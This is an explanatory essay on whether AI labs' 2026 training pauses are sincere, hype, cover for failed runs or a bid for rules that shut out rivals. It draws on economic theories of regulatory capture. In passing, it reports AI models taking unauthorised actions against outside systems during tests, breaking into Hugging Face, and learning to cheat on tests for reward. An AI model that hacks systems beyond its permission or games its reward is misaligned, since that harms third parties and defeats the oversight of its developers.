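# Whether an AI lab's safety pause would be dismissed as hype or a regulatory moat

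## What counts as a safety pause, and three cynical explanations of one

Suppose an AI lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models (regulators often say "frontier developer"), announces that it has stopped training its next model because continuing would be dangerous. An investor, a senator or a customer has to decide whether to believe it. The announcement would look much the same whether the lab was telling the truth, advertising, seeking a law that would hurt its competitors, or giving a respectable reason for stopping a training run that had gone wrong.

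A safety pause is a lab's decision to stop some or all training, internal use or release of advanced models, with safety as the stated reason. Suspicion of such announcements is common enough that the people making them now mention it themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's warnings get it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both paused some training in 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). There is now evidence, therefore, on whether a lab that pauses work meets the same disbelief as one that only issues warnings.

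### What a lab can stop

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. The model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of data, much of it text, and what it learns is stored in its numerical settings, called weights. Halting pre-training stops a new generation of models from being built but leaves existing models unchanged. When Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, the Claude models already on sale stayed on sale, as Rojas noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

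Reinforcement learning comes later. The lab sets the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and rewards it for success. Over many attempts, the model gets better at whatever earns the reward. Deutscher explains in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) that labs use the method to improve a model's reasoning. A halt at this stage holds a model's skills roughly where they are. It is also relevant to one particular danger, that a model can learn to collect its reward in ways its trainers never intended, by cheating on a test or doing harm along the way. In the summer of 2026, models from both labs took unauthorised actions against outside systems during security tests, and Nolan found that both companies cited their reinforcement learning as a source of the problem.

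A lab can also pause its internal use of a model without pausing training. Staff use a model well before customers do, to test it, write code and, increasingly, do the research that will produce its successor. Some of the risk comes from this internal use. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, and withholding the models from customers would not have prevented it. After the breach, OpenAI suspended its use of frontier models that might execute code in its research cluster, according to a bulletin from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度 包括将对最新部署模型的强化学习训练暂停两周* (2026). Anthropic's pause is narrower. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research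 on improving future ones.

Release, the last stage, is where the lab sells access and earns its money back. Customers notice a halt in releases at once, but a training halt affects them much later, if at all. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for Yicai on OpenAI's August halt, Liu (刘, 2026) writes that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the halt would affect later releases. A large lab has several models in progress at different stages, so it can truthfully announce that it has paused and that its next product is on time.

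### Five acts under one word

Labs and reporters use "pause" and "slowdown" for at least five different acts, and it matters which one a listener is judging.

A warning does not by itself stop any work. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he feared a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could, within 6 to 12 months, be capable of taking over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic could have published that warning without changing anything about its work.

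A call for everyone to slow down does not stop anything either, at least until others agree. The same essay also made such a call, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) said the four companies had endorsed "a potential pause", but Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

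In a held-back release, the lab has a working model but does not sell it. The lab loses revenue but can still use the model itself, including for research, so its capabilities may keep growing out of public view. Parekh's *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026) relays Axios reporting that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones at all.

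A partial training halt stops some runs or one stage while the rest of the work continues. The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were all partial. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said in a statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted by ABC News in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026), which is probably more accurate than the headlines about a pause.

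A full halt would stop all training of more capable models and all use of existing models to develop them. Some critics want this. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe thing is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei rejects a full halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came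 to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Only a held-back release, a partial halt and a full halt are safety pauses in the strict sense, since in those cases the lab stops doing something. These categories are easily confused. Fortune headlined its article on Anthropic's November announcement *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), but Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, so there was no finished model to release. A reader of the headline would picture a finished model being withheld, which is more dramatic than a late start to training and a better advertisement.

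### Four readings of the same announcement

The hype explanation is that the lab talks about danger, or pauses, to make its product look powerful to buyers and investors. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this is false, but in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) he explains the logic, which is that software able to wipe out humanity must also be able to do office work. A pause could make the product look even more powerful, because the lab would seem to have built something that frightens its own engineers. Alexander also mentions a related charge, that labs talk about extinction to crowd out news about plagiarism and water use.

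"Moat" is investors' slang for whatever protects a business from competition. On the moat reading, the lab warns or pauses to bring about rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Critics usually call this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. Even simple rules could do this. Olson reports that David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

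On the cover reading, the halt is real but the stated reason is false. The lab had a technical, financial or computing problem that would have forced it to stop anyway, and it cited safety because that sounded best. Liu found this suspicion among online commenters in August. One wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a template that other labs use to explain training runs that performed badly, and Liu remarks that it is hard to tell a safety pause from a bad run from outside. Liu also reports that OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its revenue growth at the time, which makes the cover reading more plausible but doesn't prove it.

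The sincere reading is that the lab stopped because it believes that continuing would be dangerous and that it can use the time to make things safer.

These readings are worth separating because they lead to different expectations about what the lab does after the announcement.

| Reading | What the lab should do next | What would be hard to square with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Publicise how capable the paused model is, and restart in time for the next launch or share sale | A pause that the lab keeps quiet, or one long enough to lose customers |
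| Moat | Tie the pause to demands for rules that weigh most on smaller or later rivals, and speed up again if the rules fail | Staying stopped with no rule in prospect, or backing rules that bind the lab itself hardest |
| Cover | Describe the danger vaguely, keep outsiders away from the run, and restart once it has fixed the fault or found the money or chips | An outside examiner who finds that the run was healthy when it stopped |
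| Sincere | Move staff and computing power onto the safety problem, and restart when it has made progress on that problem | A restart with the danger unaddressed |

The middle column separates sincere pauses from cynical ones less well than one would like. A sincere lab also has good reason to publicise a danger. It has reason to ask for binding rules too, because its competitors would keep going if it stopped alone. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News. So a pausing lab's support for regulation is not enough to decide between the moat reading and the sincere one. The content of the rules it wants might be, and so might its conduct if it doesn't get them.

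In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise everyone would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", as Berkowitz reports. This is more useful than most accusations of bad faith, because it names something the labs could do to prove the accuser wrong. But a refusal would not prove that the labs were seeking regulatory capture. Amodei argued in the same week that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead, and somebody who sincerely believes that may decline to stop alone. Compliance would not rule out regulatory capture either, since a cynical lab might accept a short pause to get a favourable law.

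### Benefiting from a pause and not believing in it

A safety pause can benefit an AI lab and still be sincere. A locksmith who warns the street about burglars will sell more locks, but he may well double-bolt his own door every night. People who are cynical about AI labs often argue that a pause benefits the lab, then conclude that the lab doesn't mean it.

Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere in his September proposals, and also that the moves "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker objected because he did not want a few people to control intelligence. Proof of Amodei's sincerity would not answer that objection, since it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A sincere person can propose a rule that entrenches their own company, and a legislator would still have to ask whether the rule is a good one.

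Evidence of benefit comes from markets and from the likely effects of a proposed rule. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening when it announced its pre-training delay on November 30, according to Nolan. This is fairly weak evidence of benefit, because nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. Amodei's essay that morning also proposed a programme of legislation, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The rise is close to useless as evidence of what Amodei believes.

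To judge whether people believe their warnings about AI, one has to look at what they said and did when they had less to gain. Alexander points to a record of a 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with others who worried about it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei had no job in tech. Alexander adds that many AI researchers without a company to promote share the fear. This seems like good evidence that the fear is real, but it doesn't settle whether labs benefit from it, since a belief held for a decade can later become useful to the person who holds it. It also doesn't explain why a lab stopped a particular run in a particular month. Leaders who sincerely fear AI may still use a safety pause to cover for a failed training run.

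A lab's behavior when safety and revenue conflict would help show its motive, especially whether it would have paused with nothing to gain. Amodei claims in the second essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

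Outsiders cannot observe what a lab believes, so they tend to look at what it gives up. Cheap talk is a statement that has the same consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about the actor because a different kind of actor would lose too much by doing it. Most warnings are close to cheap talk. A halt can be a costly signal, but only if the lab loses by it, and a 7% rise in the share price makes it harder to offer Anthropic's delay as proof of sacrifice.

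## The claim that danger talk is advertising

Written out in full, the argument behind the hype reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that a model is dangerous is to say that it is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for powerful models.
3. The labs know this.
4. So the labs issue their warnings in order to sell.

The first two premises are true of some dangers and some audiences. The third is hard to deny, since lab leaders openly discuss the accusation and sometimes make it against each other. The conclusion also requires that the labs would warn less if warnings didn't work as advertising.

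### Which dangers flatter a product

Some warnings about an AI model's dangers also describe abilities that customers may want. A model that can find the flaws in a bank's software can also help the bank repair them, and an employer may want to buy a model that could put its clerks out of work.

Other dangers are closer to defects. An arms manufacturer can boast that a weapon is lethal, because the customer will point it at somebody else, but would not boast that it sometimes picks its own targets. Similarly, a badly aligned AI agent, meaning one that does not reliably do what its makers and users intend, may be very skilled and still be a poor purchase, because the buyer has to let it into their own systems.

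Labs warn about both kinds. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on risks that included AI systems acting on their own, the misuse of AI in biology, and economic disruption. The business outlet Quartz said the argument might be sincere but read the essay as a "positioning statement" that pitched Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly. This kind of advertising differs from the one in the four steps above because it promotes the company's conscience. A warning about defects can do that quite well, at least with a customer who thinks every lab's models have the same defects.

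Quartz also called the essay's timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated a feature of Claude on the same day. This is weak evidence that the essay was marketing, since AI labs update their products so often that an essay published on almost any day would coincide with an update.

### Whether fear sells

Good evidence that warnings have raised anyone's sales is surprisingly hard to find. The available evidence is mostly share prices and anecdotes, and it differs by audience.

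Danger talk seems to put some consumers off. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) contrasted it with an Apple launch he had enjoyed the same week, and wrote that he was pining for technology that is "self-evidently useful and interesting". He is one journalist, and a sceptical one, but if the talk is advertising, he is the sort of person it is supposed to impress.

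The hype reading is more plausible for recruitment, since researchers who fear AI may prefer to work for a company that shares the fear. But Nolan reports that by the autumn of 2026, several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to the protesters. Repeated warnings give employees and allies a standard to hold the company to, and some of them concluded that Anthropic was not meeting it.

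Danger talk can also annoy powerful people. Griffing (2026) reports in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic* that two days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, President Trump wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and reminded the companies of the government's criminal and regulatory power over them. A company would not normally plan for that reaction when marketing its products, although it might accept it as a side effect.

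The second premise looks strongest for investors. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, and at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei issued some of his starkest warnings between those dates. But the rise doesn't show that the warnings helped, because investors were also watching the models improve. It shows at most that the warnings didn't stop investors from buying. The rise was also unsteady. Parekh describes talk of the valuation sliding from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before Anthropic announced a price range.

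The claim that labs warn in order to sell must also account for warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" as he left. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company would be unlikely to advertise itself this way. Shultz, who distrusts Anthropic, complained that Coxon's warnings were vague and asked for harder evidence of what he had seen inside the company. His complaint is reasonable, but it concerns the accuracy of the warnings, not the motive that the hype claim alleges.

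### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Sceptics often cite two occasions when a lab built a model, called it too dangerous for general release, and received a lot of publicity. The cases turned out differently.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news articles and automated spam. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a research paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

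Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was excessive. Within days, Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked the press coverage in a post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, presenting the model as ordinary progress with an overblown press release. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, made with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI finally released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's handling of GPT-2 as an example of caution disproportionate to the system's apparent power.

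So the warning was premature at best. It is less clear whether it was advertising. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, and it had called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. But it set up a profit-making arm in March and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, while the full model was still unreleased. The publicity may have helped with that, though nobody can say how much. OpenAI also gave up very little by withholding GPT-2, so a cynical lab and an overcautious one could both have done it.

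The second case had much higher stakes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to put it on general sale. It gave access to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that defenders could start fixing flaws before attackers had anything similar.

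Altman, who was running Anthropic's main competitor, called this "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview that month and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people the shelter. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had less of a stake. He reported in May that a Mythos scan of curl had led to one confirmed, low-severity vulnerability, and concluded that the excitement had been primarily marketing.

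Other outside results were more favourable to Anthropic's account. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos had helped it find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single release. Stenberg's result is compatible with these because curl's developers had already searched their code heavily with other tools.

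The claim about Mythos's abilities therefore held up much better than the fears about GPT-2. This rules out the version of the hype reading in which the lab invents or inflates the danger, but a true claim can still be an advertisement. The restricted release also had commercial appeal, because it put the model in front of some of the world's largest technology buyers and being on the access list became a mark of importance.

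Holding back a release is the kind of safety pause that is most useful as advertising. The lab can describe what its finished model has done, let favoured customers try it, and start selling it more widely whenever it likes.

### Burry's charge and the stock listings

The best-known statement of the hype reading in 2026 came from Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Burry wrote on X that it was "self-serving" for executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and the other big companies to talk of slowing down. He gave four reasons in the post, which Griffing reproduces. The third is the hype reading: "IPOs need hype & puffery". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.) Burry gave "we are so awesome it could become dangerous"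 as an example of the puffery.

He also made three separate arguments. He denied that large language models are AI at all, so that there was "nothing AI to slow down". He said that slowing down benefits incumbents when competition is catching up, which is the regulatory moat argument. And he said that the talk was cover for slowing growth "as IPOs look to be pushed out". This last argument fits poorly with his claim that the talk was puffery. If the listings were being delayed, the executives had less immediate need of puffery, though they may still have wanted to keep investors interested.

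Burry has his own financial interests. Huang (黄, 2026), in *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏？*, a report for the Chinese financial news agency Cailian, notes that Burry had disclosed bets against Nvidia and other AI stocks and sells a newsletter of investment opinions. In the autumn he said he hoped for a crash that would stop both labs from going public, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). These interests don't make him wrong, and it would be odd to discount his view because of his bets while ignoring Amodei's shares.

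The labs' plans to list their shares are a better test of the charge. Huang reports that both had filed papers with the American securities regulator by that summer, but their plans then diverged.

The claim fits Anthropic well, because the company had a strong reason to sound awe-inspiring in September, when Amodei published his essay. About six weeks later, on October 26, it announced its public filing for an initial public offering (Anthropic, *Anthropic files S-1 with the SEC*, 2026). On November 10 it began its roadshow, the meetings at which a company pitches its shares, and expected a price of $70 to $78 (*Anthropic launches roadshow for proposed initial public offering*, 2026). It announced a final price of $83 on November 18 (*Anthropic prices initial public offering*, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that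 the sale raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record.

The listing explanation fits OpenAI less well. Huang reports that Altman had already said the company would not list in 2026 because the timing was bad, and *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by November the listing looked likely to slip to 2027. OpenAI nevertheless paused some training in August and endorsed the September call. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had completed its own listing in June, endorsed it too. Anthropic's approaching listing may have affected what it said and when, but a listing can't be the main reason all three companies said roughly the same thing, since OpenAI had put its listing off and SpaceX had already completed one. A broader motive of keeping investors keen would explain all three, but it would also explain nearly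 anything a large company says, which makes it a much less informative charge.

The timing of Anthropic's announcement of its own delay also counts slightly against Burry's version. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 12 days after the company had fixed the price of its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that buyers in the offering had seen a plainer warning in the prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to investors. It said that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

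A cynic could point out that Anthropic might still raise about $12 billion by selling extra shares to the banks handling its share sale, but the company did not need a safety pause to make those shares attractive. The banks had 30 days to buy up to 147 million of them. Banks usually pay the offer price for such shares, so they had good reason to buy only if the shares traded above $83. The shares had dropped into the $70s in the week before the announcement but had recovered to about $92 by the last trading day before Amodei's essay.

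### What moved the share price on November 30

After the 7% rise at the opening, Anthropic's shares finished the day up 15.86%, at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value, according to Jung (정, 2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등*. Jung reports one view in the market that the safety measures had made the company more trustworthy. If that view explains the rise, the measures worked on investors as the second kind of advertising, which sells a company's conscience.

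The delay probably explains only a small part of the rise in Anthropic's stock. Reuters reported on the same day that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, treats this news and the publicity around it as the largest factor. Jung reports that the security firms Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also rose, by 11.9% and 10.1%, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4%, though none of them had delayed anything. Some investors were probably also buying Anthropic because its price had fallen the week before.

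The encryption story is awkward for the labs' defenders because the shares rose after rumours of a frightening capability spread, which looks like Burry's mechanism at work. However, the rumours did not come from the announcement of the delay. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that he wanted to tighten security for the model's weights and improve its alignment. Including that denial would have been foolish if the aim was to make the delay suggest terrifying power.

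### Whether a halt can advertise what it withholds

Defenders of the labs reply that companies in other industries very rarely promote a product by saying it might kill people. Airlines do not mention crashes in their advertisements, and drug makers list side effects because the law requires it. A pause is even harder to explain as advertising, because the company is refusing to build or sell the product it is supposedly promoting.

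The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks. Most AI warnings are about harm to the world at large, some years from now, so a customer who buys a subscription today doesn't feel personally threatened. The comparison with airlines would be closer if labs warned that Claude or ChatGPT might harm that customer next week.

The second half depends on how long the halt lasts. Anthropic delayed, by at least six weeks, a model that customers would not have seen for months anyway. It got the publicity on the first day, while any harm to the business will come later, as a weaker product line at some point in 2027, when few people will connect it to the delay. A short halt can therefore work as cheap advertising. Investors could have marked the shares down for the expected cost of the delay, but any markdown was too small to show.

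This counter-reply weakens as the halt gets longer. After six months, customers would start to notice that a rival's model was better, and they would weigh the suggestion of hidden power against products they could try. Advertising also can't easily explain sacrifices that attract no attention. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If the moves are real and lasting, that is a lot of model-building work to give up just to make an essay more convincing, though for now the evidence for them is the company's word.

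Anthropic has said that it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that decision would test the claim that the pause is advertising. Suppose that by January a competitor has released a clearly better model, large customers are leaving and the shares have fallen below $83. A lab that paused for publicity would restart, because the publicity would be over and the losses would be growing. If Anthropic instead accepted those losses and extended the delay, said which safety problem remained unsolved, and did not boast about what the unbuilt model could do, it would be hard to explain the decision as publicity. A fall in the share price on the day of an announcement would be much weaker evidence against the claim, because advertisers often misjudge their audience.

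## The claim that labs want rules that shut out rivals

If a long and costly halt helped to bring about rules that held competitors back for years, a lab could win back more than it had lost, which it could not do through publicity. Economists use the term "regulatory rent" for the extra profit a firm earns because a rule keeps out or burdens its competitors. People were accusing AI labs of seeking such rents by 2023, three years before the pauses, and the accusation draws on economics that is decades older.

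### Why a business would ask for regulation

Businesses usually complain about regulation. The classic explanation of why one would ask for it comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Stigler asked why a powerful industry would want rules when it could ask for money. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well. But newcomers would have set up refineries to claim a share of the cash. A rule that controls entry keeps the benefit among the firms already in the business. Stigler pointed out that the federal airline regulator had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

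Industries also want the state to restrict substitutes for their products, as butter producers do with margarine. In the early 1930s, when lorries were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

In AI, requiring a licence to train large models would control who can enter the market. The closest equivalent to margarine is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it, often for much less than a lab would charge.

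Stigler did not think industries get everything they want. Small firms have more political influence than their sales would suggest. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. An AI bill that exempts small companies is therefore roughly what his theory predicts, and a large lab that wanted a moat would have to expect such exemptions.

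Stigler's central claim is probably too strong. An essayist in ProMarket who otherwise admires his article lists overclaiming as its first weakness. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, prefers a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that a safety rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. American drug makers must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and a big company can afford the trials more easily than a small one. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business. So an AI lab might gain from a safety law that is also worth having.

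### Baptists, bootleggers and bar owners

The theory's best-known illustration comes from Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer regulator. He had spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed regulations in the hope of making them cheaper, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes seemed afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

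In the moat argument about AI, the Baptists are the researchers and campaigners who fear that AI could kill a great many people, and the bootleggers are the executives of the leading labs. The Baptists supply a respectable argument for regulation, which helps the executives profit from rules that shut out rivals.

Yandle's theory allows the same party to be both the Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Olson writes that its staff, up to the chief executive, sincerely believe their product might destroy humanity, even as the company prepares to sell shares. A pure bootlegger would not support a safer rule that cost it money, so cases where Anthropic did so would be evidence that its motives are not only commercial.

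The comparison with bootleggers is also flawed, because a lab that asks for licences would need one itself. Sunday closing does not hurt a bootlegger's business, since he was never selling legally. The lab is more like the owner of the largest bar in town who calls for an expensive liquor licence. He would have to buy one too, and he would gain only if enough smaller bars could not afford it.

### When a shared burden pays one firm

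Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when the bar owner's plan makes money. They imagined a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals, and a measure that raises everyone's costs. When the rivals' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its existing level of output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Written with the rivals' costs on the left, the condition is:

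ΔMC (rivals) ÷ ΔAC (leader) > 1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

ΔMC is the increase in rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the leader's average cost per unit. σ is the leader's market share. The elasticity ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and the elasticity εₛ measures how sharply rivals expand their output.

Suppose the leader has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The right-hand side is then 2, so the rule must add more than $2 to a rival's unit cost for every $1 it adds to the leader's. If the leader has 80% of the market, the figure rises to $3.50, because the remaining rivals are too small for their higher costs to move the price much. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, ε is zero and the rule only has to raise rivals' unit costs slightly more than the leader's.

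Most of the cost of complying with an AI safety rule would not vary with sales. A lab has to hire the testers and write the reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that older research on raising rivals' costs concentrated on costs that rise with output. A fixed cost instead harms rivals mainly by making them close or deterring them from starting.

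If a rule cost every lab $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and a lab with $200 million would spend 25%. The smaller lab would probably go out of business unless its investors covered the cost.

A burden of this kind is an attractive investment for the large lab, though the lab still has to earn back its own $50 million. It could do so by raising prices 0.1%, if it lost no customers, or by winning new sales. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would need $125 million in new sales, which is five-eighths of what the small lab used to sell. If the rule closed five such labs, the large lab would need only an eighth of their combined sales.

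Now suppose the same rule also delays the large lab's next model, costing it $2 billion in profit. Even if the lab took over every customer of all five small labs, it would earn only $400 million from them. The lab would profit from the rule only if it also held back large competitors or kept out newcomers for a long time. The claim that labs want rules that shut out rivals is therefore much more plausible for paperwork requirements than for rules that slow the leader down.

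This also makes a pause look like a strange way to seek a regulatory moat. Salop and Scheffman thought that raising rivals' costs was a more credible threat than selling below cost, partly because a firm can do it without giving up profit in the short run. They observed that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. A lab that wanted only such a standard could hire lobbyists and keep training. It would have reason to pause as well only if pausing raised the chance of a valuable law enough to make up for the lost profit.

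### From the licensing hearing to Sacks

The accusation became prominent after a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Altman suggesting that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether such tools should need a licence, Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. He agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away, and he called the licensing of nuclear reactors a great analogy. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not think that AI needed a new agency.

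A critic could also object to a different part of Altman's testimony. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman said that having fewer leading developers would make them easier to watch. That is true, but a company that hoped to be one of those developers would also say it.

But Altman raised the danger of a moat himself. Asked how an agency might go wrong, he said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the small group of companies in the lead. He did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers with burdens that only a company like his could handle, though he thought they would still have to comply with some rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also testified, agreed and named regulatory capture as another danger. Marcus also told the senators that, sitting next to Altman, he could see that Altman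 was sincere about the dangers.

Three weeks later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to the labs in *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He described the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source. He thought that apparent Baptists who were paid a salary or grant to spread alarm were bootleggers too. Fortune (2023) reports that he repeated the comparison on a podcast sponsored by his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

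Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar accusation that October. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, replied that he was a counterexample, since he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. But Hinton's example is consistent with Yandle's theory, in which self-interested bootleggers need sincere Baptists to persuade anyone.

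By October 2025 the target had changed from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had published an essay on why people should be somewhat afraid of AI. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies from its main duties.

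The accusers also have commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would have to follow AI rules or that build on open models. Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Olson lists the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft among the business leaders who have embraced open-weight systems, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model. Andreessen's rule about people who are paid to raise alarm would apply equally to people who profit from reassuring others. These interests are a reason to check the accusation against what the labs have lobbied for.

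### What the labs have lobbied for and against

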